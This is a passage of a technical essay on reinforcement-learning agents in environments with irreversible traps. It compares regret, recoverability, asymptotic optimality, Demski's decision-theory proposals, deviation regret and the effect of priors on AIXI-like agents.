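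$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} (u_i^* - u_i) \;\leq\; d(k,\varepsilon) + \varepsilon n, \qquad \text{where } \frac{d(k,\varepsilon)}{k} \to 0.$$

The reward lost in recovering from $k$ bad actions must therefore become small compared with $k$ as $k$ grows. If chance plays a part, the probability that the loss exceeds this limit must shrink fast enough as $n$ grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the agent's past.

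Ryabko and Hutter show that every finite Markov decision process is value-stable if some strategy visits all its states infinitely often. Any prediction task is also value-stable if the predictions don't influence what happens next. They also describe environments with infinitely many levers arranged on a ladder. Suppose the bottom lever always gives a reward of 1, all the others give 0, and the agent can climb only one step at a time. If it can return to the bottom in a single step, the environment is value-stable. If it must come down one step at a time, the environment is recoverable but not value-stable, because an agent that has climbed 1,000 steps needs another 1,000 to get back.

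Their main theorem states that for any countable list of value-stable environments, one strategy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. Without chance, the strategy works roughly like this:

- The agent assumes that the first environment on its list consistent with its history is the true one, and acts on this until its average is close to the value that environment promises.
- It then tests another environment that promises a higher average, by acting as if that one were true.
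- If the higher average doesn't appear, the agent rules out the second environment and returns to the first. If it does appear, the agent goes back and forth between the two, getting closer to each promised average every time, until its history rules one of them out.

The agent eventually settles on the true environment, though it may go on testing others forever. Because recovery is fast, the tests lose too little reward to lower the long-run average. The theorem doesn't bound how long any of this takes, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the method as intractable.

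If the environments are recoverable but recovery is slow, some strategy comes as close as we like to the best average reward infinitely often, though its average may fall a long way in between.

An example shows why speed matters. In the basic environment, action $a$ always gives a reward of 1 and $b$ always gives 0. Each positive whole number $s$ defines an alternative environment, where $a$ still gives 1, but $b$ gives 2 once the agent has played $a$ at least $s$ times and its longest unbroken run of $b$ is longer than the total number of times it has played $a$. An agent that has played $a$ 1,000 times has to play $b$ more than 1,000 times in a row to find out whether it is in one of the first 1,000 alternatives. If it is in the basic environment, this test cuts its average reward from 1 to about 0.5.

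If the agent stops testing, it misses the payoff of 2 in some alternative environment where $s$ is larger than any number it has tried. If it continues, its average in the basic environment repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below. An agent that knew which environment it was in could recover from any mistake here in about as many rounds as it had already spent, but no learner achieves the best average in all these environments.

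An agent that can recover from its mistakes may still fail to learn if the set of possible environments is too large. Suppose it has to predict an arbitrary infinite sequence of bits, of which there are uncountably many, and earns one point for each correct prediction. Its predictions don't affect later rounds, so an early mistake loses it exactly one point. But for any deterministic method of prediction, there is a sequence on which that method is wrong every time.

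### From doing well later to doing well overall

Leike uses a different definition of recovery to connect the comparison from here with the comparison from the start. Let $V^*_t$ be the best expected discounted payoff still attainable from round $t$ on, scaled so that earning 1 forever is worth 1. An environment satisfies his condition if

$$\sup_{\pi}\;\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*_t] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*_t]\,\Bigr| \;\longrightarrow\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

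where $\pi^*$ is the optimal strategy and $\pi$ is any other. This compares an agent that has followed even the worst strategy until round $t$ with one that has acted optimally since the start. The difference in what the two can still achieve must disappear as $t$ grows.

Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, with suitable discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's regret grows more slowly than $T$. Asymptotic optimality alone does not guarantee anything about opportunities the agent has already lost. In a recoverable environment there are few such losses, so an agent that learns to act well from its current position also does well compared with the best strategy from round 1.

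The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the number of rounds that the agent effectively looks ahead must grow more slowly than its age. A constant discount factor meets these requirements but makes Leike's recovery condition hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent at the wrong end of a corridor needs ten rounds without reward to reach a place that gives a reward of 1 in every round forever. With a factor of 0.9, an agent at the wrong end loses about 65 per cent of the attainable value, whether it is there in round 10 or round 1,000,000. Because this loss never shrinks, the environment fails Leike's recovery condition even though the agent can always walk back.

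He suggests giving round $t$ a weight of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, so that the agent looks further ahead in later rounds. The agent then loses about 5 per cent of the attainable value on the same walk at round 10,000, and 0.5 per cent at round 1,000,000. With such a growing horizon, any finite process where the agent can always get back to the good states meets the condition.

Conversely, low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality. In Leike's example, an agent chooses between a good lever that gives a reward of 1 and a bad lever that gives 0, and it pulls the bad lever only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in a million rounds, so its regret is tiny. But it never stops making mistakes, and with a constant discount factor, each one loses the same fraction of the agent's future value, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

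The conditions and their guarantees compare as follows:

| Condition | Guarantee | Case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against a fixed action, with finitely many actions | The first action determines every later payoff |
| Geometrically fading memory, with an opponent that responds smoothly by a fixed rule | Policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms | One action lowers every later payoff by the same amount |
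| Finite Markov process where every state stays reachable | Shortfall of order $dS\sqrt{AT}$ against the best strategy, up to logarithms | Heaven and hell |
| Value-stability, with a countable list of environments | The best long-run average, with no deadline | The ladder that the agent must climb down one step at a time |
| Recoverability in Ryabko and Hutter's sense, with a countable list | An average that comes close to the best infinitely often | The first-choice example after L |
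| Leike's recoverability, for an asymptotically optimal agent with suitable discounting | Regret that grows more slowly than $T$ | Heaven and hell, or the corridor with a constant discount factor |

Ryabko and Hutter also consider environments where some mistakes are permanent. They define a worst-case value, the long-run average reward that an agent can still be sure of achieving after any finite sequence of actions. If the environments allow a suitable form of fast recovery, a single strategy achieves at least this value in every environment on a countable list. In the first-choice example the worst-case value is 0.5, because an agent that started with L can still earn that much. In the heaven-and-hell example it is 0, so every strategy meets the guarantee. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter call the 2008 condition restrictive and drop it for finite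 lists of environments, but they require only that the agent eventually does the best it still can.

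## Is it enough to do the best one can from here?

An agent can't undo the action that led it into a trap, so perhaps a fair standard should stop counting that action against it. Under such a standard, only the rewards the agent can still earn matter. The main example is asymptotic optimality.

### The strong form and the weak form

Let $h_{<t}$ stand for everything the agent has done and observed before round $t$. Give each round $k$ a discount weight $\gamma_k$, and let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of the weights from round $t$ on. The value of a strategy $\pi$ at round $t$ is

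$$V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k u_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right],$$

and $V^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any strategy could have after the same history. Without the division by $\Gamma_t$, every value would shrink to zero along with the weights, and every agent would meet the standard.

Lattimore and Hutter define two forms of asymptotic optimality for a class of possible environments. A strategy has the strong form if, in every environment in the class,

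$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0,$$

and the weak form if the gap goes to zero on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0.$$

When chance is involved, the limit must hold with probability 1. The weak form allows serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of rounds in which they occur goes to zero. With a constant discount factor, the earlier agent that pulls the bad lever only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies the weak form but not the strong one. Leike also considers a form in which the expected gap goes to zero, which allows serious mistakes forever if their probability goes to zero.

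### Why a strongly optimal agent has to randomise

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that no strategy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, construct an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The results are compatible because Lattimore and Hutter define a strategy as a function that fixes one action for each history, while Inq chooses some actions at random. Lattimore and Hutter's abstract makes the claim about all agents, but Leike stresses that the theorem holds only for deterministic ones.

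The 2011 proof starts with an environment where "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. If the agent plays down for a long enough block of rounds, its value at the start of the block is at least 1/8 below the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, three rounds are long enough. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some round $T$ it never does so again. A second environment is the same until $T$, but after one more complete block of downs, every later down pays 1. The agent never completes that block, so it never discovers the higher payoff. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, although at least 3/4 is attainable.

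An agent that randomises need not have such a round $T$. It can always keep some chance of playing another block, and as that chance shrinks, so does the expected loss. Cohen and colleagues mention an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, and so explores infinitely often. That schedule would still not be enough here. If the agent decides independently in each round, the expected number of times it explores twice in a row is

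$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t(t+1)} = 1,$$

so with probability 1 it eventually stops completing even two-round blocks.

Inq considers exploratory plans of every length. In each round, it takes the next step of a plan with a probability proportional, up to a cap, to the information it expects to gain from that plan. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the chance of exploring goes to zero. But as long as Inq would still learn something from a plan, it has some chance of completing it. It decides again in each round whether to continue, because an agent that committed to long plans would have a low value in the middle of each one.

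An agent using Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a stretch of rounds as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable from the same point goes to zero. He also gives an example where the agent is not strongly optimal because it follows bad plans infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike's thesis leaves open whether it is.

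The theorem about Inq also requires discount weights that don't make the agent look further and further ahead as it ages. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent at round $t$ has half its remaining weight beyond the next $t$ rounds, so a thorough test of one possibility can take about as long as the agent has already lived. Lattimore and Hutter show that with these weights no deterministic strategy achieves even the weak form in every computable deterministic environment.

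### What the comparison from here gets right

Leike argues for asymptotic optimality partly because standards that judge strategies from round 1 fail. By one such standard, a strategy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose some rival does better than a given strategy in some environment. The two must differ at some point, where the given strategy is more likely than the rival to take a certain action. If the class of environments is broad enough, it includes one that leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after that action and 0 forever after any other. The given strategy does better there, so the rival doesn't do at least as well in every environment. The same argument applies to every strategy, so all strategies are Pareto optimal, even foolish ones.

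An agent can still be asymptotically optimal in environments like this. Once it has made the decisive choice, its later actions don't affect its reward, so the gap between its expected reward and the best it could get from there is zero.

The standard also rules out imitation. In the first-choice example, an agent that begins with L and then switches to R for good has a gap that never closes, while an agent that keeps playing L has no gap from round 2 on. Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to learn to make the best of whatever position it is in, including one its own mistakes produced. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes this as a comparison with the best strategy "put in the same situation". It calls the standard objective and general, but recommends some skepticism about it.

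### An agent that ruins itself can pass

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into a hell it can't leave counts as optimal, because even the best strategy would do no better from there. They regard this as unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps. In the earlier pair of environments with heaven and hell, every strategy is strongly optimal, since the gap is zero from round 2 whatever the first action was.

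An agent can close the gap by raising its own value or by lowering the best value still attainable. Suppose every environment in a class had the same button, and pressing it led to hell. An agent that pressed it in round 1 would be strongly optimal in every environment in the class without having learned anything. The learner that reduces its standard regret by damaging its own prospects exploits the same weakness.

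Leike also notes that an asymptotically optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite time. A program that acts at random for a billion rounds and then starts running Inq is as strongly optimal as Inq. For finite lists of deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter give a stronger guarantee, which limits the number of rounds in which their agent's value is more than a chosen amount below the best still attainable. A small limit rules out a billion idle rounds but not self-ruin, because the agent can walk into hell in one such round.

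### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

These examples show that an asymptotically optimal agent may ruin itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that it generally will in a dangerous environment.

They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may still receive a payoff of 1 infinitely often, but such payoffs can't make up nearly all of its discounted future. They then prove a lemma about trying everything, which applies to any plan that a computer program could carry out and any kind of situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent follows the plan from that situation for any given number of rounds, infinitely often.

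Suppose the plan is to press a red button once. The agent passes the button infinitely often but stops pressing it after 99 presses. Some computable environment is identical to the true one up to the 100th press, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 each time the agent passes the button. The agent's own value there stays clearly below 1, because it gets the same rewards as in the true environment, which never starts giving 1 forever. The gap therefore doesn't go to zero, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

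For a plan of $m$ rounds, the proof is by induction on the number of rounds. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ rounds infinitely often but completes the plan only finitely often, it is infinitely often one round away from a heaven that it can't rule out.

The main theorem concerns events that stay within reach. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan has at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of causing the event within a fixed number of rounds. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after $j$ separate attempts is at most

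$$(1-\varepsilon)^j \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts reduce this chance to about 0.00005. So with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that make up a lasting share of the rounds.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either something destroys the agent or it loses every lasting opportunity to destroy itself. The authors call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the opportunity, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer harm itself.

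It may seem strange that an agent can head for certain destruction while its gap goes to zero. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5, a jump kills the agent, and a dead agent gets 0 forever. From round 2 on, the agent jumps with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. With a discount factor of 0.9, its gap while it is alive is about $5/t$, or 0.000005 at round 1,000,000. But its chance of surviving the first $n$ rounds is

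$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n},$$

which is one in a million by that round and goes to zero. Each jump is a serious risk only in total. The comparison from here starts again in every round, so it doesn't add up the risks the agent has already run.

The phrase "destroyed or incapacitated" is somewhat stronger than the theorem. Suppose pressing a button in round $t$ killed the agent with probability $1/t^2$. An agent that pressed it in every round from the second on would survive forever with probability 1/2. Its destruction would count as inaccessible because the risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, even though pressing the button would always carry some risk. The theorem also sets no deadline, and it applies to good events as well as bad ones. It doesn't determine which come first, although an early disaster may prevent the good ones.

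How much the result matters depends on whether we should want an agent to be optimal in every computable environment. These environments include worlds where the first 99 jumps from a cliff injure the agent and the 100th leads to heaven. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Cohen and colleagues think an agent may reasonably decide, as some Bayesian agents do, that more exploration isn't worth the risk, though such an agent gives up asymptotic optimality. They conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal, and propose one in which a mentor explores on the agent's behalf.

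Researchers already knew that agents designed to keep regret growing slowly fall into traps when there are any. The 2020 theorem shows that this problem extends to asymptotically optimal agents, which meet a much weaker standard that had looked safe.

### Average decision theory with the past held fixed

Demski's proposal can also use the comparison from here. The version below isn't in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, but it changes only the quantity that the agent compares. Let $W_n(B)$ be the long-run average payoff of an agent that keeps the actions $a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}$ it has really taken and follows strategy $B$ from round $n$ on:

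$$W_n(B) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\bigl(a_1,\dots,a_{n-1},B(n),\dots,B(i)\bigr).$$

From round 2 on, an agent following $B_x$ switches to $B_y$ if $W_n(B_y) > W_n(B_x) + \varepsilon$, and otherwise keeps to $B_x$.

In the first-choice example, an agent that began with "always L" calculates before round 2 that L will average 0.5 from then on and R will average 0. It stays with L and averages 0.5 in the long run, whereas Demski's rule gives it an average of 0.

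If all these limits exist and the agent calculates them correctly, the new rule has a guarantee that doesn't need tail-dependence. While the agent follows $B_x$, its actual past agrees with what $B_x$ prescribes, so $W_n(B_x)$ stays the same from one round to the next. Each switch raises the value of the strategy in use by more than $\varepsilon$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent can therefore switch fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ times, or at most nine times with a margin of 0.1. After the last switch it follows one strategy $B_x$ forever, and

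$$A(D) = W_n(B_x) \;\geq\; W_n(B_m) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } B_m \text{ on the list.}$$

The equality holds by definition here because $W_n(B_x)$ already includes the agent's real past. Demski's proof needed tail-dependence to establish the equality. The list of strategies can be infinite.

The guarantee covers only what the listed strategies could still earn. In the earlier two-room example, holding the past fixed doesn't help an agent that has moved to the bad room unless the list includes a strategy that moves back.

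The rule also needs more information than Demski's. His averages cover a finite number of past rounds, while $W_n$ depends on infinitely many future ones. No finite calculation yields such a limit in general, so the agent would have to rely on forecasts, and early forecasts may be poor. If it had good forecasts before round 1, it would have no past to hold fixed, so comparing from here would be the same as comparing from the start. It would open with R and average 1. The figure of 0.5 applies to an agent whose forecasts come too late for its first action. The rule therefore fixes the imitation problem, but the agent would still need good forecasts before it first acts to avoid neglecting its early actions.

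### What the rounds lose

Demski reads the rounds as separate versions of the agent. On that reading, evaluating a strategy from round 1 means asking what would happen if every version followed it. Under the repaired rule, each version treats the earlier versions' actions as given. In the first-choice example, the version in round 3 therefore responds to an earlier L by playing L too, although a single rule that made every version play R would have given all but the first twice the reward.

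The repaired rule still pays in Demski's sequence of bets on digits of pi, because the later rounds contain both odd and even digits.

Doing the best one can from here becomes less reliable when the gain comes in an earlier round than the cost. Suppose that in every odd-numbered round, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent will pay $100 in the next round. In every even-numbered round, it asks for the $100. Always paying averages $4,950 per round. But in round 2 the agent already has its $10,000, so if we count only payoffs from here on, refusing now and paying from round 4 on is $100 better than paying every time.

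A single $100 doesn't change the long-run average, so an agent using $W_n$ has no reason to switch. But under overtaking or a discounted sum, which count single payoffs, the agent would refuse. The same calculation recurs in rounds 4, 6, 8 and so on. An agent that acts on it each time always refuses, and the predictor, foreseeing this, never gives it anything. An agent using $W_n$ happens to avoid this outcome through the same neglect of single payoffs that causes trouble elsewhere.

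One might reply that the agent should hold only earlier actions fixed and still count earlier payoffs. It would then pay in round 2 if, according to a trusted counterfactual, refusing would have cost it the $10,000 in round 1. This works for the split bet but not for the version in round 3 of the first-choice example, where the earlier action itself would have to be different.

Asymptotic decision theory goes further in the other direction. Its agent judges only the payoff of the current round. The table compares the three approaches.

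| What varies in the comparison | First-choice example, after starting with L | Bet on digits of pi, when asked | Bet split over two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in all rounds | Imitates R and averages 0 | Pays | Pays |
| Actions from this round on, counting later payoffs | Keeps to L and averages 0.5 | Pays | Refuses if single payoffs count |
| The action in this round only | Keeps to L and averages 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses |

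Holding more of the past fixed makes the agent better at choosing well given what it has already done, but worse at doing its part in a policy that benefits all its versions. Demski introduced the sequence of problems for the sake of the second ability, so this repair gives up part of the theory's purpose.

### Deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a related measure for agents that never stop learning and can't restart the world. Their agent has a learning rule $\sigma$ that picks a policy after each history. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to those picks, such as replacing every one of them with the same fixed policy. Over $T$ rounds, the deviation regret is

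$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}u_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}u_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_t\right]\right),$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's actual history at that point, and the horizon $H$ is long enough that anything later has little weight. The agent should make this regret approach zero for every deviation in a chosen set. A negative figure means that deviating would have done worse.

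This comparison starts from here: both expectations begin with the history the agent actually had, so earlier payoffs cancel. Standard regret changes one action at a time, but here the deviation continues for $H$ rounds, so its consequences within those rounds count. Bowling and Elelimy say that this measure isn't policy regret. It also differs from asymptotic optimality, because it averages over rounds and compares the agent with a chosen set of deviations, which may not include the best strategy.

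In the first-choice example with a discount factor of 0.9 and a long horizon, an agent that starts with L and then imitates "always R" earns nothing, while switching back to L from any later round on would gain it about 5 points. Its deviation regret for "always L" approaches 5, so the measure detects imitation. An agent that always plays L would lose about 5 points by deviating to R from any later round on, so its regret for "always R" approaches −5. The measure doesn't detect neglect of the first action, because that action can affect at most one of the $T$ terms in the sum, and that term's weight goes to zero.

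An agent that always plays R also passes, and earns twice as much per round. Bowling and Elelimy accept the general objection that deviation regret can't rank agents, since different agents have different histories and so face different comparisons. They recommend deviation regret for judging whether an agent adapts well to the situations it meets, and acknowledge that benchmarks may still need expected discounted reward.

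Deviation regret has the advantage that an agent can estimate it from its own experience, without a logical counterfactual or a second run from round 1. If the agent acts randomly enough, it sometimes does what the deviation would have prescribed, and it can reweight those occasions to estimate what deviating would have earned. But the estimate can be very noisy. An agent that tosses a fair coin between two actions matches a fixed action for 20 rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts. The agent must also keep some probability on every relevant action, which is dangerous if one of them is fatal.

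## Can a prior tell the agent how to choose before it has learned?

An agent that can learn what an action does only by taking it risks taking a fatal one. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each world it might be in, and works out how much reward every strategy would earn in each of those worlds before acting. It can therefore consider all the later effects of its first action when choosing it, but only as accurately as the prior describes them.

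### Choosing a whole strategy in advance

Let $w(\nu)$ be the prior probability of world $\nu$, and let $V_\nu(s)$ be what strategy $s$ would earn there from round 1. This can be a long-run average, or a discounted total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent picks the strategy with the highest value of

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V_\nu(s).$$

Suppose the first action, L or R, fixes every later payoff at 1 or 0. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to R being the action that leads to the 1s and 0.2 to L being that action. Starting with R gives an expected long-run average of 0.8, and starting with L gives 0.2. Randomising doesn't help, since playing R with probability $p$ gives $0.2 + 0.6p$, which is highest when $p$ is 1, so the agent plays R.

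An agent that knew which world it was in would average 1. The expected loss of 0.2 comes from not knowing this, and no strategy can reduce it, because the agent has observed nothing before round 1 that distinguishes the two worlds.

The theorem that every learner does badly in some environment still applies to an agent with a prior. If L was the right choice, this agent earns 0 forever, and it finds out in round 2, too late to change its rewards. Tossing a fair coin would have given it an expected 0.5 in either world. R looks better only because the agent averages over the worlds, so the choice is only as good as the 0.8 probability it gives to R being right. A second agent with the two probabilities reversed would play L and also expect 0.8, so one of the two agents will earn nothing even though each chooses optimally by its own prior.

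A prior can also lead an agent to be cautious. If a third action guaranteed 0.9 in every later round in both worlds, the first agent would take it and give up its 80 per cent chance of a perfect score, but it would still choose R if the third action guaranteed only 0.7.

### When exploring stops being worthwhile

A Bayesian agent explores only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The doubtful action pays 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on, where steps count from 0. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that the doubtful action never pays, and probability

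$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to each starting step $i$. This makes 1/4 for $i=0$, 1/12 for $i=1$, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent tries the doubtful action at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that the action already pays, and can then earn 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one payoff and returns to the safe action, which leaves it with $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying once at the start is therefore worth

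$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying. An agent with this prior should begin by exploring.

Now suppose the agent tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. One more trial is then worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

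which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. There is nothing special about step 100. The same bound falls below 0.5 after a failed trial at any step from 9 on. A more patient agent may keep trying for longer, and with a discount factor of 0.999 the bound guarantees that it stops only after a failure at step 999 or later.

If the doubtful action starts to give a higher reward at step 1,500, both agents may keep receiving 0.5 when they could receive 1. They would then not be asymptotically optimal, but they would lose only some of the reward. If the doubtful action could kill them, stopping early might save them.

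A Bayesian agent thus does not have to neglect its first action, but it may never learn which action is best.

### Priors that make an agent afraid to deviate

How much the agent should explore depends on its prior, so a strange prior can lead to strange behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how strange that behaviour can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI maximises its expected discounted reward under a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate. Any universal prior would be good enough if the agent could learn the rest.

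The choice of universal prior has a limited effect on pure prediction. Such a prior typically weights an environment by the length of its shortest program, so choosing a prior amounts to choosing the machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. But this result relies on the predictor seeing the right answer whatever it guessed, and an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

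Leike and Hutter exploit this difference to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always play L", and any universal prior, and let $\xi$ be the average of all environments weighted by that prior. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 forever once it deviates. The new prior corresponds to the mixture

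$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It still gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so no observation can shift the balance between them. The agent's probability for $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Deviating is therefore worth at most

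$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

The agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If $\pi$ is "always play L" and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expected more than 0.01 from $\pi$ in the first-choice example would start with L, earn 0.5 per round, and have no reason to stop.

The result can be worse than acting at random. Suppose the agent has to predict bits, and $\pi$ gets one bit in three right. A dogmatic agent sticks to $\pi$ and averages 1/3, although coin tosses would average 1/2. If it cared only about the current round, it would predict well because the possibility of hell later wouldn't affect its choice, but it would also neglect every other later consequence of its actions. An agent has to look far ahead to weigh its first action properly, but this also makes it vulnerable to a prior that gives enough weight to permanent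 harm.

Leike later proved a version of the theorem for classes of environments that don't contain the mixture $\xi$. He gives each environment a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but turns into hell when the agent deviates, and he puts much more weight on the twin than on the original. The trick therefore doesn't depend on one peculiar environment.

So for every computable policy, some universal prior makes it optimal or as close to optimal as we like. Leike and Hutter give "do nothing" as an example. Conversely, a policy that is optimal under one prior can be nearly the worst under another. To show this, they put almost all the prior's weight on an environment where the policy's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every policy that begins with a definite action scores either above 0.999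 or below 0.001, depending only on that action.

They also construct a prior that gives an agent with a lifetime of $m$ rounds no basis for choosing between policies. With two actions, it replaces each world with $2^m$ equally likely versions, one for each possible set of rounds in which the two actions are swapped. Every sequence of actions earns the same total reward on average over these versions, so every policy is optimal.

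Calling an agent Bayes-optimal therefore excludes very little unless we also specify the prior. Leike and Hutter think dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural one. They consider requiring that the machine behind the prior and some ordinary reference machine be able to imitate each other with short programs. If $m$ is large, this would exclude the prior that gives no advice. It does little to exclude dogmatic priors, since with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary machine can also imitate the dogmatic one with a short program if the policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

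The prior matters much less where the agent can recover from mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's result that in Markov decision processes where every state stays reachable, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead. A bad prior does only temporary harm in those processes. If the environment has traps, the first action may depend entirely on the prior, and no later experience can correct it. Extra exploration removes the dependence on the prior in the long run, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent must then take actions it considers very likely to be dangerous.

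### Estimates before the evidence is in

Unlike the agents above, Demski's agent can't calculate everything that follows from its beliefs, because it is uncertain about mathematics. But it could use a logical inductor to estimate the future average of each strategy on its list, instead of waiting for a record of past averages.

The agent must consult the inductor late enough for its estimates to be useful, but before it has worked out the digit of pi. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the inductor's early beliefs, after $m = f(n)$ steps, select a policy for using its later ones in problem $n$. If $\mathbb{E}_m$ stands for the inductor's estimates after $m$ steps and $U(x)$ for the payoff in problem $x$, the rule is

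$$\text{policy}_n = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[\,U(x)\;\big|\; f(x)=m \text{ and } \text{policy}(x)=p\,\bigr].$$

Now and then the agent picks a policy at random so that it can learn what the others would do.

The formula uses an unspecified problem $x$ instead of $n$ because after $m$ steps the inductor may not have useful beliefs about a number as large as $n$. If $f(n)$ is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has $m = 20$. The early evaluation of policies does not depend on which of these problems the agent faces, much as an agent that averages over rounds ignores which round it is in.

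The set of policies also has to grow with $n$, so that it eventually includes the best one. Demski warns against letting it grow too quickly. Even if each policy's estimate eventually becomes accurate, most policies in a fast-growing set would be new and poorly estimated, and the one with the highest estimate would often just be the most overestimated. If the set grows slowly enough, traders in the inductor's market can profit by betting against the top candidates, which lowers their estimates.

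Whether any stage is suitable depends on the problem. Suppose the inductor needs 200 steps before it can judge the policies sensibly, and 1,000 steps to calculate the digit of pi. Any stage between 200 and 1,000 steps works. If it could calculate the digit in 100 steps, no stage would work, because the agent would either know the digit or know too little to choose well. A slower $f$ covers digits that are easier to calculate, but Demski acknowledges that the agent must then "accept crazier possibilities" and takes longer to reach sensible policies. He regards this as a real trade-off, which the theory doesn't settle.

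In a comment, Richard Ngo suggests adding a stage, so that the inductor after $f(f(n))$ steps decides how to use the beliefs it will have after $f(n)$ steps. Martín Soto replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave the first decision to an even less informed selector. If $f$ is the base-2 logarithm, the first selector for problem 1,000,000 would have about 4 steps instead of 20. Soto argues that the problem has no general solution, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it should ignore.

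A poor early belief can also appear to confirm itself. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets a reward of 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the reward is 0. An agent that initially expects a bad result from crossing will cross only in experiments, so it gets a bad result every time. Demski sketches a proof that even an agent with the right initial belief ends up refusing to cross, for any $f$ that keeps growing. He had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubts it in a comment.

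### How binding should an early choice be?

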